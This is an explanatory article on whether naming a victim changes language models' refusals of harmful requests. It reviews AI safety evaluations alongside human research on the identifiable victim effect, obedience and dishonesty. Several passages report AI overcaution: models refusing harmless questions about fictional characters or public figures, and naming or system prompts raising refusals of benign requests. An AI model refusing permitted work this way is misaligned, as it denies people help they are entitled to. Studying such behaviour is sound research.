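# Does Naming a Specific Victim Make Language Models More or Less Willing to Cause Harm?

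## What counts as naming a victim, and how could its effect be measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some users ask these chatbots for help in hurting other people, such as by writing a threat or a smear, or finding someone's home. Developers train their models to decline many such requests. Some of the requests mention no victim, others mention a group, and a few give a full name and street address. It is not obvious whether that detail should make a model more or less reluctant to help. Psychologists have long studied a similar question about people, though mostly about helping rather than harming. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) examines the common belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal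 number of statistical victims, who are known only as part of a number or a risk.

### Levels of target specificity

Suppose a user wants a message that will humiliate its victim. The user can put this to a model at five levels of target specificity, which is how narrowly a request fixes who would be harmed:

1. Nobody in particular: a message that would humiliate whoever it was about.
2. A group: the members of the village choir.
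3. An unnamed individual: the choir's new tenor.
4. A named person: Helen Marsh.
5. A named person with an address and a time: Helen Marsh, at 14 Mill Lane, on Friday evening when she has guests.

Picking out a particular person may matter more than naming them. "The choir's new tenor" identifies a victim without giving a name. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) showed that people cared more when the victim had already been determined, even with no personal information about them. An experiment that replaces "someone" with "Helen Marsh" therefore both identifies the victim and names her, and only a comparison with the unnamed tenor would separate the two effects. The address and the time also combine two changes, since they narrow the target and supply part of a plan for delivering the message.

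The kind of person named also matters. A private individual has little defence against a smear, a politician has to put up with satire, and a fictional character cannot be hurt. Older models handled these differences badly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, including 25 privacy questions about public entities and 25 about fictional characters. GPT-4 fully refused 8% of the public set and 52% of the fictional set. Meta's Llama 2 would not say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to an overemphasis on "what the prompts ask for rather than who they ask about".

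People also find it hard to tell private individuals from public figures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined conversations on the social network X in which users had an AI system make sexualised images of people without their consent. Annotators agreed closely on the targets' perceived gender (a kappa of 0.913, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on their public role (0.441), and they often disagreed over whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. Experimenters who care about this difference should therefore decide whether each victim is private or public when they write the prompts.

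### Target, method and audience

Method specificity is how much operational detail a request asks for, and it can vary independently of the target. A user might ask for one cutting line about Helen Marsh, or for a ten-step plan for a campaign of anonymous messages against nobody in particular.

Studies do not always separate naming a victim from adding other details to a request. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) split 147 harmful requests into a topic, a requested operation and a "specificity modifier", which they defined as "the main targeting or detail phrase". Their example is "step by step", which specifies the method but not the victim. If a model behaves differently when the modifier is removed, the change may therefore be unrelated to whether a victim was named.

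Audience specification is detail about who is meant to read a text or be persuaded by it. The word "target" is confusing here because in research on propaganda it usually means the reader. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) compared simple and detailed descriptions of a "target group", such as European conservatives, that a model was asked to tailor false articles to. Those readers are victims in the sense that the article deceives them, but the person it defames may be someone else. In the choir example, a message about Helen Marsh for the choir's group chat has Helen as its target and the choir as its audience. If the user sends it only to Helen, she is both the target and the audience.

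### Two opposite predictions

One view is that naming a victim should restrain a model, because a name makes the harm vivid and the user's intent plainer. People with an idle or academic interest in humiliation seldom need to name a particular neighbour. The argument about intent does not depend on emotion, but the argument about vividness borrows from psychology, where it is less well established than it sounds. Small and Loewenstein noted that identified victims are more vivid than statistical ones and that the harm to them is certain rather than probable, but also that the limited research up to then had not supported the idea that identified victims have their effect by arousing stronger emotion.

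The opposite prediction is that naming a victim makes models more willing to cause harm. Users often supply names, habits and occasions when they ask for a wedding toast or a reference letter, so a request full of details about Helen Marsh may look like an ordinary writing task. Röttger and colleagues provide some support for this prediction. They concluded that the models they tested were overly sensitive to certain alarming words, such as "kill", and a name is not an alarming word.

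A third possibility is that the name has no effect because the model responds only to the requested act. A single model could also show different effects at different levels, for example by becoming less likely to comply when given an address but not when given a name.

### How models come to refuse

A base model, trained only to predict text, has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and behave well. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used this contrast to build its test sets, keeping only harmful prompts that a safety-tuned model refused and its base model answered.

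*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does the tuning. The model first imitates example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In the older approach, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so the model learned which prompts to answer and which to decline. Its decision could depend on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a request for the same information that was worded more suspiciously.

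For GPT-5 the company moved to scoring the answer itself. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An unsafe answer with *s* = 0 receives no reward, however helpful it is. A name would matter under the older method if it made a prompt look malicious, and under the newer one it could also matter by making a given answer more dangerous. Yuan and colleagues treat these two considerations separately. They rule out highly actionable help with wrongdoing in any case, and they call for refusing even general information when the user clearly states harmful intent.

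### Compliance, refusal and over-refusal

The compliance rate is the share of requests that a model carries out, and the refusal rate is the share that it declines. The two may not add up to 100%, because some answers fall in between. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models complied fully with 17% of harmful requests and partially with another 4%. Compliance ranged from 8% to 38% depending on the model. It also varied with the kind of harm, from 5% of requests about violent crime to 53% of those for specialised advice. So if the requests with names involve more violence than the requests without, the names will seem to cause refusals that are actually due to the violence.

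Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) includes a stock example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. The paper also explains that training a model to reject more of the harmful prompts can make it reject more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

A model's rate of over-refusal can't stand in for its rate of harmful compliance, because the two are close to independent. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both in 21 openly available models and found a correlation of −0.03. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. Airavata did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

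### Matched prompts

Matched prompts are the cleanest way to measure the effect of a name. They differ only in how they identify the target, so a difference in response can be attributed to that. Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart, and two recent papers show ways to write one. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the frame of a harmful instruction but replaces the action and object with benign ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs that name the same event or institution and differ only in what the user wants done, such as explaining it or campaigning for it. In the choir example, this gives four requests, which ask for a message to humiliate or congratulate either "someone in the choir" or "Helen Marsh in the choir".

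The refusal rates below are invented, for two imaginary models.

| Request | Model A, no name | Model A, name | Model B, no name | Model B, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (humiliate) | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Harmless (congratulate) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

A tester who tried only harmful requests would see refusals rise by the same 20 points in both models. In Model A, naming Helen Marsh raises refusals only for harmful requests, so she gains protection and harmless requests are unaffected. In Model B, adding a name raises refusals for harmless requests too, and the model refuses requests to congratulate her three times as often.

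Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, puts numbers on the difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. Let *H* be the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the rate on harmless ones, and let *z* turn a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

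*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower *c* means that it is readier to refuse anything. In Model A the name raises *d′* from 1.9 to 2.5. In Model B *d′* stays at about 1.9 while *c* drops from 0.7 to 0.1. (The plain gap between Model B's rows does widen, from 55 points to 65, which is why subtracting percentages can mislead.)

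It is reasonable to expect Model B's pattern unless the data rule it out. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. All 13 were readier to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse, but *d′* barely changed, from 2.36 with vague wording to 2.41 with the most explicit. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not vary the victim, and they tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, if a few lines of instruction mostly change a model's general caution, a name might do the same.

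Real results can also fall between the two patterns. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety prompt to a small Mistral model, it fully refused 87.5% of unsafe prompts, up from 23.5%, and 9.6% of safe ones, up from 0.8%. By the formulas above, *c* fell steeply and *d′* rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, so the model became both more inclined to refuse and better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. However, the 0.8% comes from only two refusals in 250 prompts.

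Nawal and colleagues have data that come fairly close to filling in the table, though for their mixed "specificity modifier". They counted how often seven small models called a web-retrieval tool when a user asked for help based on a given page. When the topic and operation were harmful, the models made the call 66.3% of the time without the modifier and 48.8% with it. When neutral wording replaced both, the rates were 86.3% without the modifier and 83.3% with it. The added detail therefore reduced calls mainly when the request was harmful, as in Model A, but the effect varied widely between models. On the harmful requests, Granite-3.1-8B dropped from 70.1% to 27.2%, while Mistral-Nemo-12B hardly changed. Tool calls are also a poor guide to what a model then writes, since a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal.

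In some experiments, researchers rate each answer on a scale or record a sum of money instead of counting refusals. The usual measure is then Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if answers average 3.0 on a five-point harm scale when the request doesn't name a victim and 2.6 when it does, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then *d* is 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Cohen's *d* is different from *d′*, despite the similar symbol.

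Even when two prompts are perfectly matched, their results can be hard to interpret because models react to almost any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure is weak evidence of bias. They recommend comparing every edit of interest with a neutral edit of about the same length. In a test of victims' names, the neutral edit might add a name that has no bearing on the harm, such as the sender's. If adding "signed, Peter Cole" changes the refusal rate as much as naming the victim "Helen Marsh" does, the effect is not specific to naming the victim.

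## Do people give more to a victim they can identify?

The economist Thomas Schelling thought so. In 1968 he contrasted an individual life with a statistical life, in a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein quote at the start of their paper. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed thousands of dollars for an operation to live until Christmas, he expected strangers to swamp the post office with small donations. But if people heard that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die, he expected few to shed a tear or write a cheque.

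In 1987, Jessica McClure, aged 18 months, spent 58 hours in a well in Texas. The public sent her family more than $700,000, and Jenni and Loewenstein remark that similar sums spent on preventive care could save hundreds of children. The case doesn't show which of its features led people to give. Jessica had a name and a face, she would certainly have died without help, and the accident had already happened. She was also the only person in danger, so rescuing her would save everyone at risk.

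### Which difference matters?

Jenni and Loewenstein treated these as four possible causes and wrote a pair of scenarios for each. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to act in every scenario, with the two scenarios in each pair separated so that the comparison was not obvious. The table shows how many people rated one scenario in a pair above the other.

| Possible cause | Scenarios compared | Higher, as predicted | Lower | Equal |
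|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary on her way to see her parents, or "a person" | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from bad yogurt, or ten expected deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group at risk | 25 of 25 road deaths at one interchange, or 25 of 50,000 nationwide | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide, or about to be | 12 | 24 | 50 |

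Many of the researchers' friends and colleagues proposed vividness as the explanation, but the results didn't support it. Timing had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Certainty affected the ratings, but when another group saw each pair side by side, 11 people favoured preventing the certain deaths and 8 the uncertain ones, so people may not stand by this preference once they notice it. In the side-by-side comparison, people still favoured saving a large share of a group, by 21 to 3.

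A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, first checked that the effect existed. People imagined running a hospital and turning down either a treatment for a poisoned child or a screening programme, each with a 0.1% chance of saving a life. They felt more responsible for a death when they had turned down the child's treatment. New scenarios then tested the four causes again, and only the share of the group came close to having a reliable effect. News stories with descriptions and photographs of an earthquake victim made no reliable difference.

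Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the proportion of the group saved might explain the whole effect. An identified victim is a group of one, so saving her saves 100% of it, and on this account a name matters only because it shrinks the group. But the evidence is weak, because in the second study the difference between saving two of four people and two of 1,700 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They also concede that a programme that ends every death at one interchange may sound more effective than one that saves 25 people somewhere in the country.

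### Fixing the victim without describing her

A donor who gives more to "Helen" than to "someone" may just feel sympathy for women, or for people of the age and country that the name suggests. So Small and Loewenstein revealed nothing about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 in tokens and drew cards that determined whether they kept or lost the money. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Half of these donors drew their partner's number from a bag before deciding how much to give, and the other half drew it afterwards. The number carried no information about the partner, and students never learned each other's identities. Donors gave an average of $3.42 if they drew the number first and $2.12 if they drew it afterwards (Cohen's *d* of about 0.6). The share who gave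 nothing was similar in both groups (15% and 19%), so drawing the number first mainly increased the size of gifts rather than the number of people who gave.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the effect with a real charity. They paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 to complete a survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families. Some people's letters said the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, while others' said it had yet to choose. No letter said which family it would be. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not (*d* of about 0.26), and 69.5% gave something compared with 56.9%.

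Donors in both conditions had the same information, so a preference for a certain kind of victim could not explain the gap in giving. Proportions can't easily explain it either, since the money went to one student or one family from the same pool in both conditions. This is the cleanest evidence that identification itself matters, but it is not very strong, because the *p*-values were 0.02 and 0.05, and 0.05 is the conventional cutoff for a finding.

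### Can people unlearn the effect?

Charity appeals usually differ in much more than whether the victim has already been chosen. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested realistic appeals in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and said that any donation would go to her. Another gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

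The main question was whether people would treat the two appeals more alike if they thought harder. In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In Study 3, some participants saw Rokia's story and the figures together. In Study 4, participants first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as how they felt when they heard the word "baby".

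| Study and condition | Mean gift to Rokia | Mean gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 3, separate appeals | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3, Rokia with the figures | $1.43 | – |
| 4, after questions about feelings | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| 4, after arithmetic | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

The lesson more than halved gifts to Rokia and barely changed gifts to the statistical victims, so people became more consistent only by giving less. Participants may have taken the word "more" in the lesson as a hint that people give too much to children like Rokia. Study 2 tested this by telling some participants instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no difference, and the average gift was between $1.00 and $1.43 in every condition.

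Small and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that an identified victim arouses sympathy, which deliberate thought can suppress, whereas statistics arouse little sympathy and thinking about them doesn't add any. The evidence that sympathy affected donations is weaker than the evidence that donations differed. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. However, among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, the correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three conditions.

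The $1.66 gap in donations between Rokia's letter and the figures also cannot be attributed to identification alone. Her letter included a photograph and a story, and it promised that the money would reach one child and change her life. Someone giving to a crisis affecting millions may have felt that $5 would make little difference. Small and colleagues ran Study 4 partly to address this objection, since answering a few arithmetic questions should not change how large the crisis looks.

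### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested whether identifying victims increases giving to groups as well as individuals. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. The sum required was 1.5 million shekels in either case, and the eight children would all get the drug or none would, so raising the full sum would save every child in both cases. The average amounts the students said they would give, in shekels, were as follows.

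| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the children raised offers only when there was a single child, and the increase over an unidentified child was statistically significant only when the identification included a picture. Offers for a child with a name but no picture fell between those two and did not differ reliably from offers for any of the others, partly because offers varied so widely. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a name alone has much effect on donors.

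In a second study, Kogut and Ritov also asked students how worried, upset and sad they felt. On a seven-point scale, this distress averaged 5.3 for a single identified child and 3.96 for a single unidentified one, but 4.4 for the group, identified or not. Students who felt more distress offered more money. When Kogut and Ritov adjusted for distress, the interaction between identification and the number of children became only marginally significant, so distress seems to account for part of the effect. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not show the same pattern, possibly because nearly everyone feels obliged to report compassion for a sick child.

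In a third study, which used real money, students earned ten shekels for taking part and gave an average of 6.37 to one identified child and 3.22 to eight. This single-victim effect is odd if donors want to do as much good as possible. Kogut and Ritov warn that their victims were attractive young children from the donors' own society, and they do not expect identification to help victims who arouse less emotion. Identification can also lead to harsher treatment. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers and punished them more.

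### How well does the effect hold up?

These experiments were small, and the larger ones that followed have mostly found little effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them (a Cohen's *d* of about 0.1). The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

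Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. The estimated effect fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, criticises this correction method in general. The method averages the estimates of many statistical models, and by default it gives half of the initial weight to models in which the effect is exactly zero. In the post's example, a true effect of 0.20 can shrink to 0.10 because the remaining models give more weight to small values, and then to 0.05 after averaging with the zeros. An average near zero could also hide real effects in some settings if there are opposite effects in others.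 These are fair objections to reading 0.002 literally, but they don't suggest that the average effect is large, since it was only 0.05 before correction.

Researchers who run a new experiment don't have to guess which results went unpublished, especially if they preregister it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. Maier and colleagues ran a large new experiment based on the Rokia studies. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and the 95% confidence interval went no higher than 0.3%.

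Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans online, of whom they kept 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. They offered $2.75 to a single identified child and $2.85 to a single unidentified one. They offered $2.72 to an identified group of eight and $2.70 to an unidentified one. Distress was almost the same for the identified and unidentified single child, at 5.03 and 5.04. The replicators calculated that identifying the single child had an effect of *d* = 0.62 in the original study and −0.05 in theirs, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13.

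Kogut and Ritov had shared their photographs but warned that the images were distorted and recommended new ones. Majumder and colleagues used the originals so that nobody could blame a failed replication on a change of pictures. Since the original effect had depended on a picture, poor images might have weakened it. The money was also hypothetical, although it had been in the original study too.

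The same experiment did detect other influences on giving. People who felt more distress offered more money, with a correlation of 0.59, about twice the original figure. Distress therefore seems firmly linked to giving, but it is doubtful that identifying a child increases distress. People also offered less to children introduced as Russian than to children introduced as American ($2.22 against $2.80 for the groups of eight), and nationality affected giving more than identifiability did.

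Neither replication tested Small and Loewenstein's already chosen victim, so their result rests only on their own two experiments. For the more familiar appeal with a name, a photograph and a story, the best current estimate is that identifying the victim makes little or no difference on average, though it might still matter in particular settings.

### Do concrete appeals raise more money?

Charities can also give concrete details about what they will do with a donation, without identifying anybody. Van Houwelingen and van Dijke proposed in *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (2025) that people who care strongly about loyalty respond to these details, while people who value impartiality respond to a broad cause.

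Their first experiment gave 299 British and American participants a 50-pence bonus and a chance to donate it. The concrete appeal promised to serve breakfast so that children would not go to school hungry, and the abstract one promised to address child hunger. In their statistical model, the abstract appeal raised more from everyone whose loyalty score was below a cutoff about half a standard deviation above average. The concrete appeal raised more only from people who scored at least 2.22 standard deviations above average. If loyalty scores follow a normal curve, that is about 1% of people, or four of the participants.

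Across three experiments and a survey, van Houwelingen and van Dijke consistently found that abstraction was associated with more generosity among people who valued loyalty less. They found the reverse among people who valued it highly in only two of the four studies. However, participants in the first two experiments gave more on average in the concrete condition. In the first, they gave 23.9 pence after the concrete appeal and 21.7 after the abstract one. In the second, they divided ten units of money with a stranger, and gave 4.23 after a task that made them think concretely and 3.84 after an abstract one. These averages are hard to reconcile with a model in which abstraction increases giving for most people, so the result needs an independent check. At most, it suggests that concreteness doesn't reliably increase giving.

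### A bias or a defensible concern?

Philosophers and policy scholars who have argued over the effect also disagree about loyalty and impartiality. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Douglas MacLean, who wrote that efforts to rescue identified victims "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense" when compared with what we spend on reducing statistical risks. Allan Gibbard, by contrast, held that it is immoral not to act when we can save identifiable lives. Few people would call parents irrational for doing everything they can to save their own child, but it is harder to say whether a government should do the same for a stranger's child when the money could save more people elsewhere.

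Jenni and Loewenstein think that whether policy should favour identified victims depends on what causes the effect. If the cause were vividness, such a policy would let media coverage decide who gets help, which is hard to defend. Giving priority when a larger share of a group is at risk has a little more justification. Many people would think it worse for a disease to wipe out one family or a small town than to kill the same number across a country, and they might still think so after reflection. But one can usually define the group at risk however one likes. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population takes as many lives as one that kills a tenth of the whole population, and it probably makes no sense to treat the two differently. Favouring identified victims also rewards campaigners who can point to a particular victim.

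Even if the inconsistency is a mistake, people aren't necessarily giving too much to the girl in the well. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so the only bias is in caring unequally. People could correct it by giving more to statistical victims. Jenni and Loewenstein report a related argument from the economist Kip Viscusi that every statistical victim eventually becomes an identified one, so if we value identified lives more highly, we may be undervaluing the statistical ones now.

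In the experiments, though, people who learned about the inconsistency corrected it by giving less to the identified victim. Small and colleagues therefore offer a "second best" defence of the poster child, which is that sympathy directs money to the wrong places, but people might give much less without it. This defence assumes that reasoning can't motivate donors as well as a photograph can. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. Their rational appeal used Peter Singer's argument that if we must save a child drowning in a shallow pond, we must also help distant children, along with an argument against favouring nearby victims. It increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single child.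 If this result holds up, charities may be able to raise the money without singling out a victim.

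## Are people less willing to harm someone they can identify?

The experiments on giving can't show whether people are less willing to harm someone they can identify, because withholding help and doing harm are different acts. A donor who keeps her $5 leaves a hungry child as hungry as before, whereas someone who sends Helen Marsh a cruel message makes her worse off. People often ignore distant strangers in need without much guilt, but most would feel guilty about hurting one. Even though identifying a victim seems to have little effect on donations, it could still make people much less willing to do harm. It could also have no effect, if people avoid hurting strangers whether or not they can identify them.

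Psychologists can't let participants do serious harm, so they use fake electric shocks and small sums of money. They also have to give participants a reason to do harm, since few would otherwise. In the main experiments, the reason was an order, a profit or a grievance.

### Harm under orders

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public as "teachers" in what he told them was a study of memory. An experimenter told the teacher to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, using 30 switches that went from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When teachers hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with lines such as "The experiment requires that you continue." Uzelac and Yang describe the procedure in *Obedience to Authority*, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

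Milgram varied how close the teacher was to the learner. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the number of people who obeyed to the end against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Where the learner was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, without crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In the next room, screaming | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
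| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner's screams made a difference of only one person in 40, but obedience dropped when the learner was in the room. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that closeness to the learner still reduced obedience after they accounted for other differences between the conditions.

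However, the learner was an identified victim in all four conditions, because the teacher always knew which man would get the shocks. The conditions varied in whether the teacher could hear, see or touch him. Adding the name "Helen Marsh" to a request identifies a victim without bringing her closer in any of these ways.

Other variations changed what the teacher knew about the learner, which is closer to what naming someone does. In three conditions the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. In each, between 19 and 26 of the 40 teachers still went to 450 volts, and the pooled analysis found no effect of this detail. In another condition the learner was the teacher's friend or relative, and only 3 of 20 teachers obeyed to the end. A personal relationship seems to have protected the learner much better than a personal fact did, though the sample was small. Naming a stranger is more like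 mentioning heart trouble, because it gives the teacher a fact about the learner without creating a relationship.

The teacher's own part in the harm also mattered. When teachers only read out the words and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. This role is closer to that of a chatbot writing a cruel message for a user to send. When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, only 1 in 40 went to the maximum, so most people who gave the highest shock were probably reluctant. Closeness to the victim may have made it easier to act on that reluctance.

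Milgram's comparisons have well-known weaknesses. He ran the conditions at different times, mostly with 40 people in each. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often strayed from the published script and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. If the shocks were harder to believe in under some conditions than others, that could partly explain the differences in obedience.

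Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb avoided the problem of timing by testing closeness in a single randomised experiment, described in Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). They assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 participants (71%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of 80 (88%) when he was elsewhere. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 90. Having the experimenter in the room increased obedience by a similar amount.

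A virtual-reality version by Slater and colleagues is more relevant to harm done through a screen. Uzelac and Yang report that participants who communicated with a virtual learner only by text were less affected emotionally and more compliant than those who saw and heard her. But even participants who care about a learner may not refuse. In Milgram's recordings, many teachers trembled or stammered, and some stressed the correct answers to help the learner, yet continued with the shocks.

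### Harm for profit

Fraud gives people a reason to harm strangers without anyone ordering them to, and its victims are often hard to identify. Ethical Systems' *Why It's Important to Know Who the Victims of Corruption Are* recounts a 1980s scandal over specialty pipe for power plants. Companies passed the pipe down a long chain of buyers at inflated prices, with kickbacks along the way. Those near the start generally didn't know who would finally pay. Some joked that anyone could be a victim, including themselves, and felt this meant that nobody was. By some accounts the practice lasted about 40 years, though the profits might have kept it going even if everyone had known the victims.

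In three experiments, Yam and Reynolds (2016), in *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior*, found that participants treated anonymous people worse than identifiable ones. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims in the first experiment, divided a payment less fairly with an anonymous partner in the second, and cheated an anonymous person more in the third.

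Yam and Reynolds propose that people's behaviour depends on anticipated guilt, the guilt they expect to feel if they go ahead. Anticipated guilt fully mediated the effect in all three experiments, meaning that anonymity no longer reliably predicted behaviour once the analysis accounted for this guilt. This kind of analysis can't prove that guilt was the cause, because something that accompanies guilt, such as worry about what the victim would think, could produce the same pattern. Also, only the cheating experiment clearly involves harm. Withholding a product is closer to refusing a donation, and an unfair division falls in between.

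If guilt restrains people from causing harm, spreading the harm over several victims might weaken that guilt. Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer (2016), in *Careful Cheating*, asked students to predict 20 coin tosses and report how many they got right. Each success they reported earned them money at an opponent's expense. Nobody could check the reports, but honest players should average ten. In the first study, students reported an average of 10.82 successes against a single opponent and 11.49 against a group of four.

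The difference disappeared in a second study that spelled out the cost to each member of the group. Students reported an average of 12.32 successes against an individual and 12.11 against a group. A third study compared the two ways of describing the group's loss. Students reported an average of 10.62 successes against an individual, 10.84 against a group when told each member's cost, and 11.57 against a group when told only the total cost. Amir and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to cheat a group when they can tell themselves that each member loses little.

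The evidence for this is modest. In the first study, the reported *p*-value of 0.028 comes from a model that also includes the students' thinking styles and their interaction with the type of opponent. A plain comparison of the two averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The experiments varied the number of victims and the description of their losses, but the single opponent was as anonymous as the members of the group. The results suggest that a request might be easier to refuse if it makes clear what each person would suffer, even when it names nobody.

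### Does it depend on how long people think?

Many more experiments allow a less direct comparison between victims. They mainly tested whether people are more or less honest when they rely on intuition. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 studies with 12,711 participants, who could earn money or another benefit by lying. Each study compared a control group with a group that relied more on intuition, for example because the researchers had rushed or tired them. The victim was abstract, such as the research budget, in 57 studies and concrete, such as another participant, in 16.

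With an abstract victim, relying on intuition made people more likely to lie, multiplying the odds by about 1.46 (a log odds ratio of 0.38). If 30% of the control group lied, for example, about 39% of the intuitive group would. With a concrete victim, relying on intuition made almost no difference (a log odds ratio of −0.04). Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have a selfish impulse to lie and a social impulse not to hurt others, and that a concrete victim strengthens the second enough to cancel out the first.

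These numbers don't show that people lie less to concrete victims overall, because they compare intuitive and deliberate decisions about the same kind of victim. The difference between the two kinds of victim also narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), only 16 studies used a concrete victim, and results varied enormously between studies. Moreover, a research budget isn't a statistical victim, because it isn't a person. People may steal more readily from an institution than from a person, whether or not they can identify the person.

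Thirty of the 73 studies used depletion, which means tiring people with a demanding task or depriving them of something such as sleep. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* that psychologists now doubt whether the demanding tasks affect behaviour much. Cheng's team therefore preregistered a new test that used a time limit instead, and analysed data from 764 people in China.

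Participants rolled a virtual die three times on their phones and reported the first roll, earning one to six yuan depending on the number they reported. In the concrete condition, they learned they were sharing a pot of seven yuan with another player, so a higher report would leave that player with less. In the abstract condition, they shared with nobody. Half of each group had 13 seconds to finish, and the rest had no time limit. Cheng and colleagues expected the time limit to increase cheating against an abstract victim and reduce it against a concrete one. The table shows how many people cheated.

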